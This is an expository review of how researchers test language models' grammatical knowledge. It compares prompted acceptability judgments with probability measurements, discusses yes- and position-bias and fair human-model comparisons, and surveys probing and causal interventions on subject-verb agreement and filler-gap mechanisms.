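The models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Because half of the sentences were grammatical, a model with overall accuracy $A$ and a share $Y$ of "yes" answers has an accuracy of $A + Y - 0.5$ on the grammatical sentences and $A - Y + 0.5$ on the ungrammatical ones. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

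| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

davinci3 did very well on grammatical sentences mainly because it said "yes" to almost everything. The models also contradicted themselves. On average, about 1.8 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. Counting only the more common answer made the bias worse, with "yes" winning for 85% of sentences.

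People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones. They also became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated, while the models showed no general improvement. Dentella and colleagues argued that anyone who has learned a rule should reliably recognise violations of it. They concluded that the models were insensitive to the violations and could not serve as models of human language ability.

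davinci3 accepted 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones. Grammar therefore affected its answers weakly, so "insensitive" is slightly too strong. A strong bias toward accepting sentences can make such an effect hard to see.

Newer models still have biases of this kind, at least outside grammar. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" in logic problems and others towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found biases in ten frontier models' answers to moral dilemmas. A "yes" can reflect the model's verdict, a preference for the word, or a preference for whichever option comes first, and a single question isn't enough to tell which.

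### What a question adds to the test

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a question tests both whether a model has the grammatical rule and whether it can report the result of applying it. A researcher can measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words, ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and measure the same two probabilities after the question. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but actual models may not.

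Hu and Levy tested three models from the GPT-3 family and three versions of Flan-T5, a smaller Google model trained to follow instructions. For each of 735 sentence pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, asked the model to judge each sentence separately, and asked it which of the two was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Every model that beat chance when asked was more accurate choosing between two sentences than judging them one at a time. Across their experiments, answers tended to match the probabilities less well as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

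Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks the rule. They also suggested treating a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this kind of distinction for language models. People often correct their own errors when they have more time, but extra time doesn't change a model's probabilities, so Katzir takes its errors to reflect its competence. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning first.

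Probabilities are also outputs, so they don't measure competence directly either. Hu and Levy's results support the narrower claim that asking a model for a judgment adds another source of error, at least for the models they tested.

### The same sentences with different scoring

In 2024, Hu and colleagues wrote a closely matched partner for each of Dentella and colleagues' sentences and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two. The GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding. People's accuracy on centre embedding was also low, at 47.1% in the 2023 data. The lower a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) was compared with its partner's, the more people had accepted it (correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3).

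Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences like it. Other supposedly ungrammatical sentences used "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers allow. Someone who accepts these sentences may have a slightly different grammar.

People had also answered by pressing one key for "correct" or another for "not correct", while the models could write anything. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, to answer C or N, the bias towards "correct" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than people did. The answer format therefore explains davinci3's bias but not its poor accuracy.

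Besides their argument about probability thresholds, Leivada and colleagues objected in their reply that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one. This was partly because each sentence needed a partner. They also objected to comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities, since Hu and Levy themselves had argued that the two are not interchangeable. They also pointed out that Hu and colleagues had accepted some strange answers. When one model responded to a test sentence with "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final "C" as a correct answer.

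The mismatch between judgments and probabilities is the most serious of these problems. The odd reply shows a fault in the coding, but one example isn't enough to tell how much fixing it would change the totals. Dentella and colleagues had also put their sentences online, so newer models might have been trained on them.

The critics' follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, again found that models were less accurate on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, especially ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard.

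### Do answers and probabilities agree?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) applied both methods to 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It used 1,048 pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry*, and asked eight different questions about each pair. All the models beat chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured, and the larger ones did better when asked, so Hu and Levy's result doesn't extend to large models.

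The two methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of pairs on which the methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average kappa was about 0.25. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs with each method. The two results would match on 82% of pairs by chance, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. The model would then be right when asked on about two-thirds of the pairs it fails when measured.

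Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. A better match would be evidence that the answers carry information specific to that model. The answers did contain information about grammar, but they predicted the similar model's probabilities just as well. This may be because models learn from texts about language which sentences people call wrong, as they learn other facts. Song and colleagues allow that larger closed models might behave differently.

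#### In 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs. They describe Song and colleagues' result as showing that chat models retain grammatical knowledge they cannot articulate, but this fits only part of the result, since the largest models did better when asked for a judgment.

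Chen and Jumelet tested base models, trained only to predict text, and chat versions trained further to follow instructions. They either compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences or asked it which one was grammatically correct. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family, with every language weighted equally.

| Model | Base, measured | Base, asked | Chat, measured | Chat, asked |
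|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 54.8% |

The base models score within 9 points of each other when measured, but 30 points apart when asked for a judgment. Someone who had only asked Llama would think it had learned almost nothing about agreement. The chat version of Gemma 4 is the only model that scores higher when asked than when measured, by about 6 points. White and Arase found a much larger gap in the same direction for a Gemma 4 chat model on English.

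Training for chat lowered the measured score in all six families. Chen and Jumelet call this an "alignment tax" and interpret it as a loss of grammatical ability. However, they scored base models on plain text and chat models on sentences formatted as part of a conversation, so the format may account for part of the drop. Context affects scores. When they preceded each sentence with a line naming its language, in that language ("Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" for German), average accuracy rose by about 2 points for both base and chat models.

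They also switched off the reasoning that some of these models can do before answering, so the "asked" columns show immediate answers. Models that reason first might do better.

#### Answering by position

A model asked to choose between two sentences may prefer the first or second option regardless of content. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* tested for this by asking 19 models about 1,444 pairs twice, with the order of the sentences reversed the second time. Ten of the models nearly always picked the same position, so they chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. One 4-billion-parameter model with this training chose the same sentence about two-thirds of the time, while a 12-billion-parameter model was among the ten that answered by position.

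One model had the third-highest accuracy when asked for judgments, although it chose consistently in fewer than a fifth of pairs. The scoring method suggests an explanation, because it averages the model's preference for the correct sentence over the two orders. If a model always favours answer A by 5 units of log probability and the correct sentence by 0.3, the correct sentence has an advantage of 5.3 when it is A and −4.7 when it is B. The average is 0.3, so the pair counts as correct even though the model would answer A both times. Averaging can therefore reveal a weak grammatical preference that a user would never see in the model's answers. The paper instead takes the result as a sign that such scores reflect a preference for a position.

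For five of the six types of pair, the models scored 8 to 12 points higher when measured than when asked. The exception was the vocative, the form that standard Ukrainian requires for addressing someone, as when "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". There the models averaged 15.3% when measured and 32.5% when asked, so they usually preferred the wrong form with both methods. A model adapted to Ukrainian scored 95.0% when measured by the mean probability per token, so a model can prefer the correct form on this test.

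The vocative also shows a limit of measuring probabilities, which reflect what people write, and that may differ from the official standard. A company that wants to know whether a model can explain the standard form to a customer has to ask the model. Probabilities are more relevant if the company wants to know which form the model tends to write.

### Models that can only be asked

Researchers can only ask many leading models for a judgment, because the companies don't release the probabilities needed to score a sentence. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models, and it had never provided them for its chat models. Researchers can still measure open models, but they can't assume that a closed model would give the same results.

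*Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) started from 150 contrasts in *Linguistic Inquiry*, removed two duplicates, and used eight versions of each remaining contrast, for a total of 1,184 sentence pairs. Liu and Reiter asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the more acceptable sentence, 50 times for each item. They compared the models' choices with the answers of 307 native speakers from an earlier study.

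People chose the sentence that the linguists preferred about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. GPT-3.5 scored lower and was less consistent. The results changed little across three wordings of the instructions.

The most accurate models were not the most human-like. Liu and Reiter compared how models' and people's accuracy was spread across types of grammatical phenomena, using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one set of scores would have to shift to match another. With the main instructions, the distance from people's scores was about 2 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy was often close to 100%. People were least accurate on ellipsis, at about 80%, while the models consistently did worst on binding, the rules for what pronouns and reflexives can refer to.

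Newer closed models also score far above the near-chance results of 2023. In Tang and Qu's study of benchmark labels, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the majority of native speakers on more than 90% of BLiMP pairs. The models chose between two sentences, which is easier than judging one alone, so these results don't show whether they can reliably judge single sentences.

Repeating a question doesn't recover the missing probabilities. If a model picks the first sentence in 40 of 50 attempts, the researcher can estimate that it gives this answer about 80% of the time, but can't infer much about how likely the model is to write either sentence. Answers and probabilities agreed weakly in the open models Song and colleagues tested, so good answers from a closed model are only indirect evidence about the grammar behind its own writing.

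### Nested agreement and unequal preparation

Even when researchers measure probabilities, a comparison with people can be unfair. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested agreement in sentences that contain one subject and verb inside another:

- **Short:** The keys that the man holds are…
- **Long:** The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…

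The transformers, which included four sizes of GPT-2, made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds") in the short version. In the long version, they did worse than chance when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Both the first noun and the nearest noun then agree with the wrong verb, "hold". The models still did better than chance on the outer verb ("are"), which is farther from its subject, so length alone can't explain the failure. People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder, but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers process syntax in a brittle way compared with people.

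Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, replied that the human participants had been better prepared than the models. They had completed 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, and were told after each one whether they were right. They also knew they were in an experiment and should look for errors. The models had received only the beginning of each test sentence, with nothing to indicate that careful grammar mattered.

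Lampinen tested Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and put a few correct sentences before each test sentence. These examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentence. Lampinen still compared the probabilities of the two verb forms, so the model didn't have to answer a question.

- **With no examples,** Chinchilla did worse than chance in two of the hard conditions.
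- **With two examples,** both of the short type ("The computer that the children build is fancy"), it made fewer errors than people in every condition.
- **With eight examples,** at most two of them long, it made fewer than 10% errors in every condition.

Given the same examples, a version with only 7 billion parameters also did better than people, so the improvement doesn't require a very large model.

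Lampinen's harder sentences make it unlikely that the examples only taught Chinchilla to match the inner verb to the second noun, instead of bringing out a rule it already had. That shortcut would work on the original test, where the inner verb agrees with the second noun, as it does in both short examples. The harder sentences start with another plural noun and an unfinished clause, so the correct subject is the third noun and the shortcut would always give the wrong verb. Chinchilla made many more errors on these sentences, but still fewer than people had made on the easier version. Adding more plural nouns just before the verb had a smaller effect, and errors stayed below 20%, so the model wasn't simply matching the verb to the nearest noun.

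Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance when they first met the hardest sentences, even after practice. They may have needed experience with the task as well. The comparison still isn't exact, because people were tested in Italian and the models in English, and because people could report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models had to choose at the verb.

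### What a matched comparison requires

The table shows how the conditions differed in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Dentella and colleagues | Pressed one of two keys | Wrote free answers |
| Hu and colleagues, probabilities | Judged single sentences | Gave probabilities for pairs |
| Lakretz and colleagues | Italian, 40 practice trials with feedback | English, no examples |
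| Lampinen | The same human data | English, two or eight examples without feedback |

A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences in the same language and format, either singly or in pairs. When researchers ask a question, they need to give both the same instructions and possible answers, and balance the order of the options. Both should get comparable practice, and the results should separate first attempts from later ones, since people improve during a session.

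Researchers should also compare models with people's answers, not only with a linguist's labels. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* re-examined sentences that critics had used to fault GPT-3 without reporting human judgments. All the sentences were hard to process or contained errors that people often make, so the researchers had 120 people rate them and also collected ratings from GPT-4o. A model that accepts such a sentence may be departing from the rule in the same way many speakers do.

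Dentella and colleagues worry that allowances for models could go too far. If a defender can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the instructions and examples before they see any results, and by giving people the same help. Lampinen did not tune the examples to improve the scores and tried several sets with different words, so the result is less likely to depend on one lucky prompt. But the human data came from the earlier study, so nobody has yet shown how well people would do on these sentences after reading only two or eight examples.

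## Does a passing score show that the network represents syntax?

A passing score doesn't show that a network represents syntax, because networks that work differently inside can make the same choices. Suppose two models both choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". One may have identified "keys" as the head of the subject, while the other may have only stored whether the first noun was singular or plural. Harder sentences can distinguish these two models, but they can't rule out every shortcut. Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer to make a prediction.

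A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from a network's activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. To find out, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations and letting the network continue. If its predictions change as expected, the network was using what they changed.

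### Correcting an LSTM's record of the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used both methods on the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had released. They ran it on 1,000 sentences with five words between the subject and the verb and saved its activations at every word. They labelled the activations as singular or plural, according to the main verb, and trained a separate probe for each of ten components of the network.

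Averaged over the words of the sentence, the probe for the upper layer's memory cell predicted the correct grammatical number 91% of the time when the LSTM had chosen the right verb, but only 65% of the time when it had chosen the wrong one. The difference was already visible at the subject, before any attractor, so some agreement errors seem to start with a poor record of the subject.

The researchers then tried to repair that record. They paused the LSTM just after the subject and had the probes predict the verb's number. They compared the predictions with the correct answer and shifted the activations slightly to reduce the probes' error. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

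With the correction, the LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce ones. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41 (35 instead of 32), and the second is 18 more out of 369. The correction hardly changed the LSTM's perplexity on a small sample of text, so it didn't disrupt prediction in general.

The procedure needs the right answer in advance, so it is a way to study a network rather than improve one. The results are evidence that the LSTM uses a stored grammatical number to choose the verb, but they don't show how it identifies which noun is the subject, because the researchers chose the word at which to intervene.

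### Do clearer trees go with higher scores?

Other probes are trained to recover a sentence's whole structure, usually as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from which probes recover trees more accurately also do better on BLiMP. They used 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained three types of syntax probe on about 40,000 newspaper sentences. Two types estimated how far apart any two words are in the tree, and the third predicted which word each word depends on. They scored each probe by the share of links it got right.

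They also trained a control probe on a task without syntax, estimating the distance between two words in a standard set of word vectors that ignore context. If the control predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntax probes did, the syntax probes' success might only reflect generally richer activations.

The table shows how much of the variation in the 32 models' overall BLiMP accuracy each probe explains, after a correction that can make the figure negative. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong.

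| Probe | Variation explained | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tree distances | 4.9% | 0.12 |
| Tree distances, larger probe | 3.5% | 0.16 |
| Word that each word depends on | −3.3% | 0.998 |
| Control, at the layers best for tree distances | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| Control, at the layers best for the third probe | 11.7% | 0.03 |

None of the syntax probes predicts accuracy to a statistically significant degree. The best predictor is a control, though its effect is also tiny. On individual phenomena, the only syntax probes with a significant result are the two distance probes, which predict accuracy on reflexives like "themselves". But the control predicts accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well, so a single match of this kind could be a coincidence.

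Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing doesn't predict test performance at all, but 32 models are too few to establish that. The first row of the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult paradigms. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". They checked whether the distance probe recovered the critical link and whether the model solved the pair. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched (both right or both wrong) in only 40 to 60% of pairs for most models. Unrelated outcomes would match about as often. If a probe found the link in 70% of sentences and the model solved 60% of pairs, the outcomes would match by chance in 0.7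 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases.

#### Bad probes or bad tests?

The probes may miss the information the models use. They test for trees drawn according to one set of conventions, which link the subject of "have alarmed" to "alarmed", even though the subject agrees with "have". Agarwal and colleagues had to drop sentences where this happens, which left 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement paradigm and 345 of the 1,000 in the other. They also chose the layer where whole trees were easiest to recover, but a model may work out agreement in another layer.

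The tests also may not require syntax. A model can solve both agreement paradigms by matching the verb to the first noun, regardless of how well it represents the tree. In the other two paradigms, which contrast "what" with "that" before a gap, models' general preference for "that" can hide how well they represent the structure.

Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations is right. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model uses its tree. If all 32 models already represent trees well enough to solve BLiMP, making the trees easier to read wouldn't raise their scores.

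### Reading grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rather than to recover a syntax tree. The network's probabilities distinguish the two poorly when the sentences are unpaired, and the researchers wanted to know whether its activations distinguish them better.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the end of each sentence to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They chose the best layer with held-out sentences of the same kind, so neither training nor layer selection used benchmark sentences.

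In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe and sentences written by linguists. They averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences and subtracted the average over ungrammatical ones to get a direction, $\theta$. After centring the activations on zero, they classified a new sentence with activations $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ was positive.

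| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 50,000 from ordinary text, plus damaged copies | 1,600 from LI-Adger |
| Layer | Best of all layers | Last |
| Models | 6, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 25, with 14 million to 14 billion |
| BLiMP pairs, probe minus probability | About +1 to +13 points | −13.4 to +6.89 points |
| BLiMP unpaired, probe | AUC of 0.71–0.79 | Clearly above chance on 13% to 94% of the paradigms, depending on the model |
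| BLiMP unpaired, probability | AUC of 0.58–0.62 | Not compared |

Wang and colleagues' probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, both in pairs and unpaired, with a larger advantage on unpaired sentences. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's accuracy on pairs was 88%, compared with 75% for probability, and its AUC on unpaired sentences was 0.79, compared with 0.58. Although trained only on English, the probes also did better than probability on unpaired Dutch sentences, but they did worse on Dutch pairs. On English pairs, they did much better than probability on polarity items and worse on ellipsis.

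In Li and Kim's study, the probe did much worse on pairs than probability did in small models, but the gap shrank with model size and reversed in some of the larger models (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). Part of this trend may come from their method. Wang and colleagues used a more flexible classifier and a choice of layers, and their probe was already about 5 points better than probability in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Li and Kim acknowledge that both differences could matter.

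Li and Kim tested whether these probes just measure probability in another form by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned probability would get most ordinary sentences wrong, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. In a separate experiment, the probes could detect an error at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before it. Wang and colleagues' scores also correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31). Their probes were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a measure of grammar should be.

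This is good evidence that the activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a way that the output probabilities don't fully reflect. But neither study changed the activations to see whether a model's predictions would change too. Li and Kim also say that nobody has yet connected the distinction to a representation of sentence structure. A model might recognise many separate kinds of error without building a syntax tree for any sentence.

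### From present to used

The difference between present and used can be large. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information from the activations had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. (Further tests suggested that the nesting information helps the model direct its attention, so it may not be entirely unused.)

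#### Turning a singular subject into a plural one

The clearest intervention on agreement is by Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They used BERT and sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" hidden. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Run BERT on other sentences and save 4,000 sets of activations from the position of the subject, half from singular subjects and half from plural ones. Each set is a vector of 768 numbers.
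2. Train a linear probe to tell singular from plural. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations.
3. Erase everything along that direction and train another probe on what is left. Repeat until there are eight directions.
4. Take a test sentence, measure how far its activations extend along each direction, and push them to the opposite side.
5. Let BERT finish its computation and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

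If $\lambda_j$ is how far the activations $h$ extend along direction $b_j$, the new activations are

$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j b_j$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the push. If an activation vector extends 3 units in one direction, $\alpha = 1$ reduces this to 0 and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it to −3. Hao and Linzen's main results use $\alpha = 5$, which changes it to −12, a much stronger push than a simple reversal. Smaller values of $\alpha$ had a weaker effect of the same kind.

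Erasing the subject's grammatical number from BERT's activations should reduce its accuracy to about 50%, the level of chance. Reversing the number should make BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time. When Hao and Linzen changed the activations of every word in the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. BERT was therefore treating most singular subjects as plural and vice versa.

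Researchers also traced where BERT stores the subject's grammatical number. In sentences where only the subject reveals its number, changing only the subject's activations in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. But in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and changing only the subject's activations had no effect. In the last layers, the number information had moved to the position of the hidden verb.

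The intervention was also specific, because applying it to words other than nouns and verbs didn't affect how well BERT predicted them. The same change along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by about 53. Hao and Linzen found similar results in 25 other BERT models trained from different starting points. They point out that this method can't prove that a model doesn't use some information, since an intervention may fail just because the probes found the wrong directions.

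### How does a model find the subject?

Hao and Linzen showed that BERT uses the subject's number, but the structural rule also requires it to find the right noun. The subject comes first in their sentences, so BERT could have been using the number of the first noun. The same problem affects an agreement experiment by Sharma and colleagues. Their small transformer was over 99% accurate with zero to three attractors, and blocking its attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The attractors were in prepositional phrases after the subject, so a first-noun rule would also work equally well with any number of them. The equal accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut based on position, although Sharma and colleagues argue that it does.

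Earlier research had found four attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb back to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend only to another noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is…". If GPT-2 uses these heads to identify the subject, it should now assign a higher probability to "made" than to "blooming" as the next word.

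They scored the preference so that 1 means GPT-2 predicts as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 as if "bed" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2's predictions still fit the true subject better. Redirecting the four heads did not have a significantly larger effect on this score than redirecting four random ones, though it did on a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words. GPT-2 may have other ways of finding the subject, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. The experiment used only 48 sentences and one small model, but it shows that a head can track a grammatical relation closely without being essential to the model's predictions.

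#### One rule or several mechanisms?

A model that gets agreement right in several constructions may still handle them differently. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) tested individual neurons. They switched the subject between singular and plural, recorded a neuron's value, and then gave the neuron that value while the model read the original sentence. The more this shifted the model towards the wrong verb, the more the neuron contributed to agreement.

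In GPT-2, the contribution of the most important neurons kept rising towards the last layers when the subject was right next to the verb. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the contribution peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two separate mechanisms. A high score on "The athlete confuses" may therefore be weak evidence of how GPT-2 handles "The mother behind the cars approves". However, constructions with similar syntax shared more of their important neurons, so the mechanisms have some relation to structure.

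*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) found that newer multilingual models use many of the same attention heads for agreement in different languages. But the study prompted the models to conjugate a verb that came right after a pronoun, so they didn't have to search for the subject. The shared heads may choose the verb's ending without helping to work out the structure of a sentence.

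Filler-gap dependencies offer a better test of a general rule, because the same dependency appears in sentences that look different. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied seven filler-gap constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". They used activation patching, which copies one component's output from a sentence with a filler into a matching sentence without one, or the reverse. If the model's expectation of a gap changes to match the sentence the output came from, that component carries information about the filler.

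In the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, the same few attention heads in the middle layers did this in all seven constructions, but a comparison task about capital cities showed a different pattern. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the components they had identified, accuracy on acceptability benchmarks improved. They found no such common mechanism for "any" and "ever" across eight contexts that allow them, such as negation, questions and "only". So a model could score equally well on two phenomena but have a general mechanism for only one.

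Interventions can also mislead if they involve training. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for intervention methods, reports strong results for distributed alignment search, which learns from examples what part of the activations to swap. Kumon and Yanaka found that this method's results varied greatly on new words, while those of activation patching, which needs no training, stayed consistent.

A network could also use one mechanism for several constructions without representing their structure. The heads that Kumon and Yanaka found could be implementing a linear rule, such as "expect a gap after any earlier filler", which gives the right answer in all seven constructions. This rule would fail on islands, where the grammar doesn't allow a gap, but their set doesn't include any. Repeating the intervention on islands would show whether the same heads stop signalling a gap there.
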